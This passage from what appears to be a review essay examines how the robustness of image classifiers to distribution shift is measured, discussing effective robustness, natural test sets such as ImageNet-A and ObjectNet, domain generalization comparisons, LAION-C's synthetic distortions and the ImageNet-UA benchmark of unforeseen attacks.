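The model with the highest accuracy on one of these test sets is not necessarily the most robust, because it may also have lost the most accuracy under the shift. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Model A is right on 80% of ordinary images and 75% of shifted ones, while model B is right on 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points to the shift and A lost only 5.

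To correct for the head start, Taori and colleagues ask how well a model does compared with what its clean accuracy would lead one to expect. They call the difference *effective robustness*:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the expected accuracy on the shifted set for a given accuracy on the ordinary set. It comes from a line fitted to the rescaled accuracies of 78 ImageNet classifiers with no special robustness training. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

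Suppose that A and B got their scores on ImageNetV2. Using the simpler line from Recht and colleagues, A's expected accuracy would be 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%, so its effective robustness would be 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points. B's expected accuracy would be 79.7%, so its effective robustness would be −3.7 points. (B's figure extrapolates the line a little, since no classifier in that study exceeded 83% on the original test.) The relative corruption error used with ImageNet-C makes a similar correction, but it compares each model only with AlexNet rather than with a trend across many models.

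A training method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, *relative robustness*. If f′ is the model f after some robustness treatment, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

If A were B after a new kind of training, the treatment would have raised effective robustness by about ten points, but τ would be 75 − 76 = −1, so the model would be slightly less accurate on shifted images than before. Models trained to resist deliberate attacks show a similar pattern. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but for ResNet-50 networks the average relative robustness was −8.5. They lost less accuracy between frames than their accuracy on the original frames would predict, but ordinary networks were still right more often on the worst frames. Taori and colleagues count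 a treatment as useful only if both measures are positive.

Measuring effective robustness depends on having a line that closely fits the clean and shifted accuracy of ordinary models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong relationship between the two accuracies for many models and datasets, including the camera traps and one of the satellite collections in WILDS. The relationship was weaker for the WILDS tissue slides and for some synthetic corruptions. When ordinary models are scattered widely around the line, a model a few points above it may not be unusual.

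The measure also becomes ambiguous when models have different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared ImageNet classifiers with models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of images with accompanying text. The YFCC models seemed more robust when clean accuracy was measured on ImageNet's test set, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was measured on held-out YFCC images. In each case, the group that seemed more robust had low clean accuracy on the other group's data, so the measure predicted low accuracy for it under shift.

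CLIP, a family of models that learn from images and their captions, is far more accurate on several natural shifts than ImageNet classifiers with the same clean accuracy. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out the size of the training set as the reason, since changing the size alone leaves this advantage, called effective robustness, the same. But CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so part of its lead may come from the choice of clean test.

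### Photographs chosen to defeat a classifier

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues collected natural photographs and kept only those that ResNet-50 got wrong. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify wildlife. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on several crops of each photograph and deleted it if either version recognised any crop or gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. That left 8,925. Limiting repeats of the same mistake cut the list to 1,452, from which they picked 80 clear pictures by hand. The full set has 7,500 photographs in 200 categories. They estimate that their graduate students could label about 90% correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.2% correctly.

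Scores on ImageNet-A follow a different pattern from those on the other natural test sets. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, compared with about 1.1 on ImageNetV2. A single line cannot fit these results, so they used two that meet at ResNet-50.

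The bend comes from the filter, which removed almost every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly. If Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered with a stronger network, the bend would presumably have come at a higher accuracy. Taori and colleagues compare ImageNet-A with Swag, a test of common-sense reasoning about text, whose makers filtered it in a similar way. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new language model, BERT, reached 86%. Tests filtered this way may be hard mainly for the models that exist when the tests are made.

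ImageNet-A measures more than the quirks of one network, because classifiers of quite different designs also misclassified its photographs. Training on images repainted in the style of artworks greatly improves robustness to synthetic corruptions, but it added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. That comparison used a ResNet-50, though, and ImageNet-A had been filtered to remove photographs that the same network classified correctly.

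### Cost, mixed causes and foresight

Natural test sets are expensive. Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and had to discard nearly half. Some workers had photographed a picture on a screen because they didn't own the object. At about a minute and a half per photograph and ten dollars an hour, taking the photographs would have cost roughly $24,000, not including the cost of checking them.

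Researchers can save money by reusing data. Koh and colleagues adapted datasets that specialists had already collected, and *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict movements, splits an existing dataset so that unusual situations appear only in the test. But there are still few natural tests, so the coverage assumption is a problem for them as well. Taori and colleagues admit that they cover only a small number of the possible natural shifts, and that others would remain a concern even if models mastered all of these. The tissue slides in WILDS come from five hospitals, only one of which supplies the final test, and Koh and colleagues warn developers not to tune their methods to it.

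Critics also object that natural shifts mix several causes. Recht and colleagues suggest that ImageNetV2 might contain smaller objects, odder poses or more photographs with special filters, but they don't know. A developer who learns that a model lost 11 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 has little idea what to fix.

The shifts a model meets in use have mixed causes, and testing each cause separately can miss their joint effect. In a WILDS dataset of satellite images, the model's accuracy differed between regions of the world only when the test images also came from later years than the training images. Separate tests for region and year would not have revealed this.

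Testers can also check whether the shift caused a model's poor performance. Koh and colleagues do this by training a second model partly on data from the test source and running both models on the same test data. In a task of finding heads of wheat in field photographs, the ordinary model scored 49.6% in unfamiliar countries and the second model scored 63.3%, so harder photographs alone don't explain the ordinary model's lower score. With records of police stops in New York, large differences in accuracy between racial groups remained even after training on the worst-served groups, so Koh and colleagues concluded that distribution shift was not the cause. This method measures the overall effect of a shift but doesn't show which part of the change did the harm. Synthetic corruptions remain the better tool for that question.

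The objection most relevant to the purpose of these tests is that a shift is no longer unforeseen once it has been published. Developers who have read about ObjectNet can train on their own photographs of chairs lying on their sides. To guard against this kind of preparation, Barbu and colleagues forbid any training on ObjectNet and put a one-pixel red border around each image so that people can recognise copies in other collections. They also automated the collection of images so that they could replace the whole set regularly. They made one exception to the training ban, for an experiment in which they retrained the last layer of a network on eight ObjectNet photographs per category. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 photographs per category it reached only 50%.

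Recht and colleagues found some reassuring evidence about the repeated use of a public test. Developers had spent years tuning classifiers on the same ImageNet test images, yet each point of improvement on those images came with a 1.11-point improvement on new photographs. If the developers had merely fitted the old images, later improvements should have been smaller on the new ones. But those developers were trying to do well on ordinary photographs, not preparing for a particular shift they had read about.

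ImageNet-C is just as public, and its shifts are easier to prepare for, since training on ObjectNet's rotations takes new pictures of the objects.

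## The case for naming the shift first

Researchers treat scores on corruption benchmarks and natural test sets as measures of a model's robustness. On a third view, robustness in general can't be measured, because a model is robust only to particular kinds of change. The claim "this model is robust" would then be incomplete unless it specified the change. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) call the general problem "ill-posed", meaning it has no definite answer as stated, in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, a comparison across 172 pairs of datasets.

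### No guarantee without assumptions

The theoretical argument starts from the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Suppose a classifier has to label three new photographs as cats or dogs. There are eight possible sets of correct labels, and whatever the classifier answers, it gets an average of 1.5 labels right across them. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states the general result: averaged over all possible distributions, no classifier beats random guessing on the test set. Any preference for one training method over another therefore depends on a belief about which distributions are likely. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that without some further assumption, picking the method that does worst on held-out data is just as good as picking the one that does best.

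Taken literally, the no-free-lunch theorem would make ordinary test accuracy worthless too, because its average includes a vast number of worlds in which the labels follow no pattern. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a learner with a built-in preference for simple rules can succeed on all problems that have some structure. But that preference doesn't help when two equally simple rules fit the training data and make different predictions elsewhere.

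*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that such disagreements rule out a general guarantee even when the learner has a short list of candidate rules and knows that one is correct. Suppose there are three yes-or-no rules and infinitely many possible inputs. At least two of the rules must agree on any given input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training data come only from those inputs, no amount of data will show which of the two rules is correct. A guarantee therefore has to specify which inputs are seen in training and which are met later. For example, a proof that a model trained on five-digit sums will handle longer ones covers only changes in length.

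These are worst-case results, so one method may still do better than its rivals on most of the shifts that actually occur. But nobody can state that claim precisely without specifying the shifts. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) therefore defines its measure of performance relative to a set of environments, and describes the research as "a quest for assumptions". *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) identifies some sufficient assumptions and proves that several of them are also necessary.

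### Two classifiers and two shifts

A hypothetical pharmacy uses a camera to sort tablets of two drugs, which arrive in equal numbers. In the training photographs, shape indicates the right drug 85% of the time and colour 98% of the time. One classifier uses shape and another uses colour. Later, either the manufacturers swap dyes, so that colour indicates the right drug only 2% of the time, or the dyes stay the same but someone smears the lens, which hides the tablets' outlines and leaves their colours visible.

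| Photographs | Shape classifier (% correct) | Colour classifier (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 85 | 98 |
| Swapped dyes | 85 | 2 |
| Smeared lens | 50 | 98 |

Each classifier works under one shift and fails under the other. The colour classifier would score higher on an ordinary test, and the developer could not foresee the dyes from the training photographs.

Averaging over both shifts doesn't settle which classifier is more robust, because the result depends on how the shifts are weighted. If swapped dyes account for a share w of the shifted photographs, the shape classifier is right on (50 + 35w) per cent of them and the colour classifier on (98 − 96w) per cent. The colour classifier is therefore more accurate when w is below about 0.37, and the shape classifier is more accurate above that.

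*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of the first shift. Colour matched the label 98% of the time in training and 2% in the test. A model trained only to minimise errors was right about 99% of the time in training and 14% in the test, while a rule that used only shape stayed near 85% in both. The paper calls shape the causal feature, and researchers often recommend relying on such features because they should be more stable. For a camera, following that advice means predicting that colours will change more often than outlines become hard to see.

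### The best method changes with the shift

Wiles and colleagues tested this dependence on a large scale. They described each image by attributes, such as an object's shape and colour. The model had to predict one attribute while the distribution of another changed between training and testing. The change took one of three forms:

- *spurious correlation*, in which two attributes go together in training but not in the test, as drug and colour did with the tablets
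- *low-data drift*, in which some values of an attribute are rare in training, such as a handful of red objects, but common in the test
- *unseen data shift*, in which those values are missing from training altogether.

The study trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. No method was best in every case. CycleGAN, a network that makes extra training images by changing one attribute of existing ones, did best under spurious correlation. Pretraining on ImageNet before training on the task did best under low-data drift. It also did well overall on unseen values, but other methods beat it on tissue slides and wildlife photographs. Random colour augmentation was essential on two datasets of simple objects but lowered accuracy on tissue slides.

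Wiles and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell from the dataset alone which method will work best, and that researchers should evaluate algorithms in the context of their intended use. Their results also offer some evidence of general robustness, since pretraining and augmentation greatly outperformed ordinary training in many settings.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, found a sharper reversal. They divided datasets into two groups. In the first, test images contain new features, and in the second, a familiar feature changes its relation to the label. Of 15 specialised methods, three ranked above ordinary training on the first group but below it on the second, and two others did the opposite. However, the ranking counts wins and losses on individual datasets, so it can exaggerate small differences. One of the two top-ranked methods on the first group had a lower average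 accuracy there than ordinary training (69.7% against 70.5%).

### Methods built for unseen domains

*Domain generalization* aims to prepare models for new sources of data, or domains. Developers train on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and look for patterns that hold in all of them, hoping they will also hold in the next one. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested eight of these methods under equal conditions on seven datasets. Their baseline, *empirical risk minimization*, pools the training domains and minimises the average error.

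The researchers hid one domain at a time for testing, tried 20 combinations of settings for each method and repeated the study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. The baseline averaged 67.0% on the hidden domains, and the eight specialised methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%.

Those figures come from choosing each method's settings without looking at the hidden domain. On one of the datasets, which contains handwritten digits with misleading colours, a method called invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% and the baseline scored 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose the settings using labelled examples from the hidden domain, invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% and the baseline scored 58.5%. The method did have an advantage against this shift, but developers could get it only if they already had examples of the shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that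 every such method makes an untestable assumption about what stays the same across domains, and that "only time can tell if we have made a good choice".

More recent comparisons on other kinds of data mostly agree. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no alternative training objective was significantly better overall than the baseline. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of inputs such as video, sound and text. On sentiment analysis, the best specialised method beat the baseline by one point. On motor fault diagnosis, the best reached 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for the baseline, so their description of the gains as "marginal" doesn't fit every task. But the method with the highest average on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults,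 below the baseline.

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) extended the design of Wiles and colleagues to combinations of shifts, with 26 methods and more than 100,000 models. They found that a method which helps against one shift tends to help against others, even if it was designed for only one. This supports the common-robustness assumption and is harder to reconcile with the case for naming the shift first. Data augmentation did especially well. On datasets with controlled shifts, four augmentation schemes raised the average accuracy of a small network from 62.4% to 69.8%.

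In the same table, however, the four schemes averaged 51.2% on three datasets with natural shifts, while the plain network averaged 53.9%. Augmentation helped on those datasets only when the network had been pretrained (68.3% against 61.6%). The benefit carried over more reliably from one constructed shift to another than from constructed shifts to natural ones.

### Stating the operating conditions

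Naming the shift means writing down the conditions in which a system is supposed to work and drawing the tests from them. Companies that build automated vehicles call these conditions the *operational design domain*. For a small shuttle bus, it might consist of mapped streets in one town, speeds up to 40 kilometres an hour, daylight, and dry weather or light rain.

Testers can divide each condition into levels and combine them. Four levels of daylight, three kinds of weather and five kinds of street give 60 combinations. Averaging the results, weighted by how often each combination occurs in the town, gives an estimate of how well the shuttle will perform in service. The separate results show where it is weak. Testing combinations matters because Jeon and colleagues found that several shifts at once usually did more damage than one.

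The range has to specify how strong each shift is, as well as its name. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that a model's advantage under one shift may disappear when the same shift becomes slightly stronger. "Light rain" therefore needs a figure in millimetres per hour, and a good result at that rate is weak evidence of how the model will perform in a downpour.

Developers who know the shift can also choose a training method to suit it. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) offers a way to measure three kinds of shift between the training and test data to guide that choice. An operator who knows a system's limits can stop using it outside them, provided that somebody or something notices when conditions have changed. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns an alleged failure to notice such a change.

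### Shifts missing from the list

A list of named conditions leaves out any that its authors didn't think of, such as the backlog of requests that Waymo described after the San Francisco blackout. Wiles and colleagues also admit that it is unclear how to pinpoint the precise shift in a given application.

Defenders of named shifts can reply that general benchmarks don't test unforeseen shifts either. ImageNet-C is itself a list of 15 corruptions, and its score is evidence about other changes only if the coverage or common-robustness assumption holds. With a stated range, the operator at least knows which conditions the evidence covers. But there may be no sensor or human supervisor watching for an unforeseen change, so the system may leave its range without anybody noticing.

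Test-time adaptation is another response, and it doesn't require anyone to predict the shift. After each batch of unlabelled images, an algorithm usually changes the model slightly to make its predictions more confident. As Huzaifa and colleagues explain, this relies on the observation that many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing its top answer. The colour classifier in the pharmacy would remain confident after the manufacturers swapped dyes, so this kind of adaptation would reinforce its mistakes. Small errors can also accumulate over long periods. Occasional correct labels counteract both problems, but someone has to supply them. On one test with natural shifts, the method that Huzaifa and colleagues propose had an error rate of 57.2% with at most one label for every two batches, compared with 58.0% for an earlier method that used one label per batch. Unlabelled data alone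 are less dependable, and in a comparison on ten datasets described in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), they often failed to improve on a strong baseline.

The theorems concern all logically possible shifts. Far fewer shifts occur in the world, and the common-robustness assumption may still hold among those, so the theorems leave open whether a general test is useful.

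## The case for deliberately unnatural distortions

A test measures general robustness only if the model has not trained on the distortions it uses (the novelty assumption). Web-scale training makes this assumption hard to defend for any realistic distortion. Cameras or software produce the distortion, people upload the results, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen them.

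Li and colleagues therefore don't consider it a defect if a test looks highly artificial. The test is meant to measure how a model handles distortions it hasn't been trained on, not to imitate any particular change.

Training on augmentations that resemble the test also prepares a model for it, which is why Mintun and colleagues built another set of corruptions, ImageNet-C-bar. But developers choose their augmentations and can list them, which they can't do with everything in a collection of a billion images.

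### Familiar images in web-scale data

Much of this research uses LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Li and colleagues searched it for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related concepts, and easily found similar images for all four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital). Their search doesn't show how many such images LAION-400M contains or how much they help a model.

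Two studies of CLIP measured how much it helps to train on images similar to the test images, though they used drawings instead of corruptions. CLIP does far better than classifiers trained on ImageNet on sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) and on paintings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R). This may be because it learned to recognise objects in any style, or only because its training data included many sketches.

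In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed from CLIP's training set, LAION-400M, the images that most resembled the test images. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. To catch close matches as well as copies, the researchers used an existing CLIP model to turn each image into a list of numbers, and compared the lists. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar, so that LAION was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was.

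Deleting 8.3 million images this way and retraining CLIP from scratch lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A classifier trained on ImageNet with the same clean accuracy would be expected to score roughly 14%, so close matches accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead. On ImageNet-R, a similar deletion lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

This method removed a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembled a test image. Sketches of other animals and objects stayed in, so CLIP could still learn what sketches look like. A year later, largely the same team removed the whole style. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases. Renditions were mostly sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. The team trained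 classifiers on these labels and used them to sort a version of LAION with 200 million images. Between 8% and 14% of these images appeared to be renditions, compared with at most about 1% of ImageNet. Renditions also made up at least 6.4% of the images that remained after the 2023 deletions.

Researchers kept 57 million images that a classifier labeled natural with high confidence, trained CLIP on those alone, and compared it with CLIP models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images in the wrong style.

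| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when it had not trained on any. The proportional loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more photographs would probably not close the gap. Training on more photographs did help somewhat, because models then needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that most of CLIP's apparent robustness to new styles came from having seen those styles, which challenges their 2023 result.

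This evidence is indirect for ImageNet-C, because neither study set out to train CLIP without blurred or noisy photographs. That experiment would be harder to run, since a person can usually tell whether a picture is a painting, but blur comes in every degree and most photographs have a little. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their finding to hold for other kinds of shift, but expect some of those shifts to be difficult to define well enough to filter out.

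### How LAION-C distorts a photograph

LAION-C avoids the filtering problem by changing the test instead of the training data. Li and colleagues also wanted each distortion to test an ability relevant to recognising objects. Like ImageNet-C, the benchmark has five severity levels for each distortion.

| Distortion | What the algorithm does | Mildest and strongest settings | Ability it is meant to test |
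|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each small tile with another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 and 28 pixels wide | Seeing the whole despite misleading parts |
| Stickers | Scatters small patches of other photographs over the image | 100 and 1,200 patches | Seeing the whole despite misleading parts |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 and 20 regions | Recognising objects without texture |
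| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short coloured lines that follow its contours | 224 and 60 columns | Recognising objects without texture |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping circles, squares and stars | 150 and 1,000 shapes | Completing a partly hidden object, and not relying on colour |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid | Brightness changes of 50 and of 150–255 | Adapting to local lighting |

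The choice of abilities reflects known differences between people and networks. Many networks rely heavily on texture, such as fur or scales, and misleading local detail easily causes errors. People can mentally complete a partly hidden object even as infants, and they don't depend much on colour.

The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. Since people can't quickly choose among 1,000 categories, Li and colleagues merged 285 of them into 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat, chair and tool. Random guessing would therefore be right 6.25% of the time. For each class, they selected 273 photographs that showed no object from another class. Applying six distortions at five severities to these photographs produces 131,040 images, enough for a 3-point difference between two models to be statistically significant.

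### Evidence that the distortions are new

To compare the benchmark with LAION, Li and colleagues used a measure called the *Fréchet inception distance*. A network turns every image into a list of numbers, its features, and the measure compares how the features are distributed in two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two collections, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are matrices that describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when the two collections have the same averages and the same variation. With features from a CLIP-trained network, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

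This shows that LAION-C is less typical of LAION, but not that LAION lacks such images. If 1% of LAION-400M were glitched pictures, a model would have four million examples to learn from, yet they would hardly change the averages. LAION probably does contain some, since the code for the Glitched distortion was inspired by a public program that gives pictures this look. Li and colleagues aim only for distortions that seldom occur, and they made this one more intense than an earlier research version. Intensity also raises the distance, because a heavily altered image is unlike an ordinary photograph whether or not the model has trained on similar ones.

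The LAION-C paper's other argument is that if models solve one test almost perfectly and do badly on another, the harder test is probably less familiar to them. Good models' scores levelled off near the top on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C. But a test can be hard for other reasons. At the highest severity, LAION-C's stickers hide about 92% of the object, which would be difficult even for a model trained on many images with stickers.

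A further experiment helps distinguish between the two explanations. Li and colleagues took a large network trained on LAION's two-billion-image collection and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs altered with the six LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical lines and from 88.2% to 97.8% on Luminance checkerboard. At the highest intensity of Vertical lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%.

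Their purpose was to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them, and most did. The gains are also better evidence than low scores alone that the distortions were new to the network. If web-scale training had already included many images with vertical lines, training on more of them should have helped little. The checkerboard is the least convincing of the six because the network handled it well from the start, through either familiarity or general robustness.

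The size of the gain is uncertain for two distortions, Stickers and Geometric shapes, because the paper's breakdown by severity doesn't match its summary. For Stickers, the breakdown implies averages of about 45% before the extra training and 61% after. For Geometric shapes, it implies a starting average of about 12%, but the summary gives 64%. Both the breakdown and the summary show a clear gain. But at the strongest Stickers setting, the network reached only 14.3% even after the extra training, so there may be little left in those images to recognise.

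### Models against people

Low model scores on LAION-C would be no great concern if people had also failed on it. Li and colleagues tested 19 university students in a darkened room, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each student saw 600 distorted photographs, each for 2.5 seconds, and had two seconds after each one to click on one of 16 icons. Students earned a small bonus for each block of images in which they did well. Each student saw two of the distortions, so only about six people saw each distortion.

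The researchers also tested 58 vision models, from older networks trained on ImageNet to large ones trained on web-scale data. The table gives average accuracy over the five severities.

| Distortion | Best model (%) | Best person (%) | Average person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
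| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |

The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and easily beat them on the other three, though people still did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. EVA, a very large network, had the highest overall score at 67.5%, compared with an average of 55.2% for the best people and 19.9% for a ResNet-50. In the 2018 comparison described earlier, people had stayed accurate on distortions that caused the networks of the time to fail.

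Li and colleagues call this result reassuring. If the distortions really are new, the best models have become better at handling unexpected input and their progress on older tests did not come only from practice, which supports the common-robustness assumption. The newest systems in the comparison are two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%). They are several generations behind the models of late 2026, which may well do better.

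The models did not succeed in the way people do. Li and colleagues compared mistakes with a measure called *error consistency*:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each is right on 60% of images. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them. If they actually agreed on 66%, κ would be 0.14 / 0.48, or about 0.29. Mistakes on exactly the same images would give a κ of 1. The real values reached about 0.45 at most.

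The difference matters most for Stickers. Some models still classified images correctly when the patches covered nearly the whole object, and Li and colleagues think these models used the bits of background still visible, such as water around a boat. A model that identifies boats by their surroundings might score well on Stickers but fail on a boat in a car park.

Some models may also have had relevant practice during training. EVA learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why such models do well with covered objects. If so, the distortions differed from the training images but resembled the training task. This can't be the whole explanation, because the large version of BEiT v2, which also learned by filling in patches, scored 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric shapes.

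### Holding out whole kinds of attack

A distortion can look natural and still be new to a model. ImageNet-UA, the benchmark of unforeseen attacks by Kang and colleagues, includes fog and snow, but an algorithm adjusts them to make the particular model under test fail. In the snow attack, it changes properties of the snowfall, such as the intensity of the flakes, step by step to increase the model's error. Light snow adjusted this way causes more errors than heavy random snow. The model may have seen thousands of snowy photographs in training, but not these images, because the attack creates them for that model.

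Developers could still train against the snow attack itself, so the benchmark keeps whole kinds of attack for testing. In the first version, developers were expected to know the two standard attacks of the field. The L∞ attack limits how much any single pixel may change, and the L₂ attack limits the total change. Kang and colleagues then tested on six others, including fog, snow and an attack that warps the image, and asked developers not to train on them. For each attack A they calculated

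UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the accuracies of models trained against A),

with both sums over the same six attack strengths. A score of 100 therefore means that a defence works as well as one built for that attack.

Kang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a robustness test has to be new to the model. They trained networks against the L∞ attack and varied how large a change the attack could make. When they raised the limit from 4 to 32, the score against that attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against the six held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Anyone who had tested only with the training attack would have concluded that training against larger changes made the network more robust. The best network of this kind, trained against the L₂ attack, scored 50.7 on the held-out attacks, so it was about half as robust as purpose-built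 defences.

Kang and colleagues later rewrote the benchmark, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, and increased the number of attacks from six to nineteen. Eight are for the test, and the other eleven are available for tuning defences. Some imitate familiar damage, such as compression or pixelation. Others, such as rings of wood grain or scattered coloured polygons, don't look like anything a camera would produce. Two of these resemble the Glitched and Geometric shapes distortions in LAION-C. The rules forbid training against any attack in the test. The score is now the model's average accuracy over the eight test attacks, with each attack measured at its worst case.

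An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%. Training against the L₂ attack raised this to 13.9% but lowered clean accuracy by 20 points. DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled images and not against attacks, scored 27.7%. Another large network, ConvNeXt-V2, scored 19.2% even though the L∞ attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Broad improvements in vision models had therefore made them somewhat more robust to attacks they weren't trained against, much as Li and colleagues found with distortions.

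Some combinations of methods carried over too. In tests on small images, a network trained against the L∞ attack scored 37.3%, one trained with a data-augmentation method called PixMix scored 15.0%, and one trained with both scored 45.1%.

ImageNet-UA is less informative about shifts that no adversary has designed. Kang and colleagues found that results on ImageNet-C correlated with results on random versions of their attacks. When the algorithm adjusted the attacks to the model, the pattern of scores looked more like that for the standard attacks. A road operator worried about snow needs to know how well a classifier performs in ordinary snowfall, and its performance on the worst possible arrangement of flakes is a poor guide to that.

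### Does being new make a test useful?

The way Li and colleagues chose their distortions weakens any conclusion from low LAION-C scores. They started with a larger pool, found that current models performed well on the simpler distortions, and kept more challenging ones. They then set the strengths so that, at the highest severity, either people or a mid-sized network did no better than guessing. Good performance on an unfamiliar distortion is evidence of robustness, but this procedure tends to discard that evidence. The scores therefore can't show how often models fail on unfamiliar input in general.

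LAION-C uses deliberately unnatural distortions because a benchmark has to leave room for models to differ. When every good model gets nearly everything right, as on the 16-class version of ImageNet-C, the test can't separate them. This justifies using LAION-C to compare models, and it does separate some that perform about equally on clean images. Two mid-sized vision transformers had clean accuracies of 85.4% and 85.5%, but LAION-C scores of 36.4% and 47.1%. The model trained on web-scale data had the lower LAION-C score, though the two also differed in how finely they divide an image.

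Li and colleagues overstate this advantage in one place. For nine models trained on LAION's two-billion-image collection, they report a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other shifted tests. But the four models with this training in their main results have averages ranging from 36% to 57%, a much narrower spread. The 27-point figure comes from running the models at every severity, so a good part of it probably reflects the gap between mild and severe distortions.

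LAION-C also ranks models much as ImageNet-C does. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means that they put about 83% of all pairs of models in the same order. Li and colleagues emphasise the disagreements, which they take as a sign that LAION-C exposes weaknesses ImageNet-C misses. But the agreement suggests that ImageNet-C scores still reflect more than practice on blur and noise, because otherwise they should be a poor guide to which models can handle mosaics and stickers. The agreement may, however, arise simply because some models are better at everything, including clean photographs.

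Li and colleagues describe LAION-C as a proxy for unseen challenges and recommend it because of how they built it. The largest gap in the case is that they did not check whether models with higher scores make fewer mistakes in real use after a change nobody planned for. All six distortions cover or scramble parts of a picture and leave the object in its usual place, seen from its usual angle. A hospital that changes its staining method or an ecologist who moves a camera creates a different kind of problem. For such changes, a LAION-C score is informative only if the common-robustness assumption holds.

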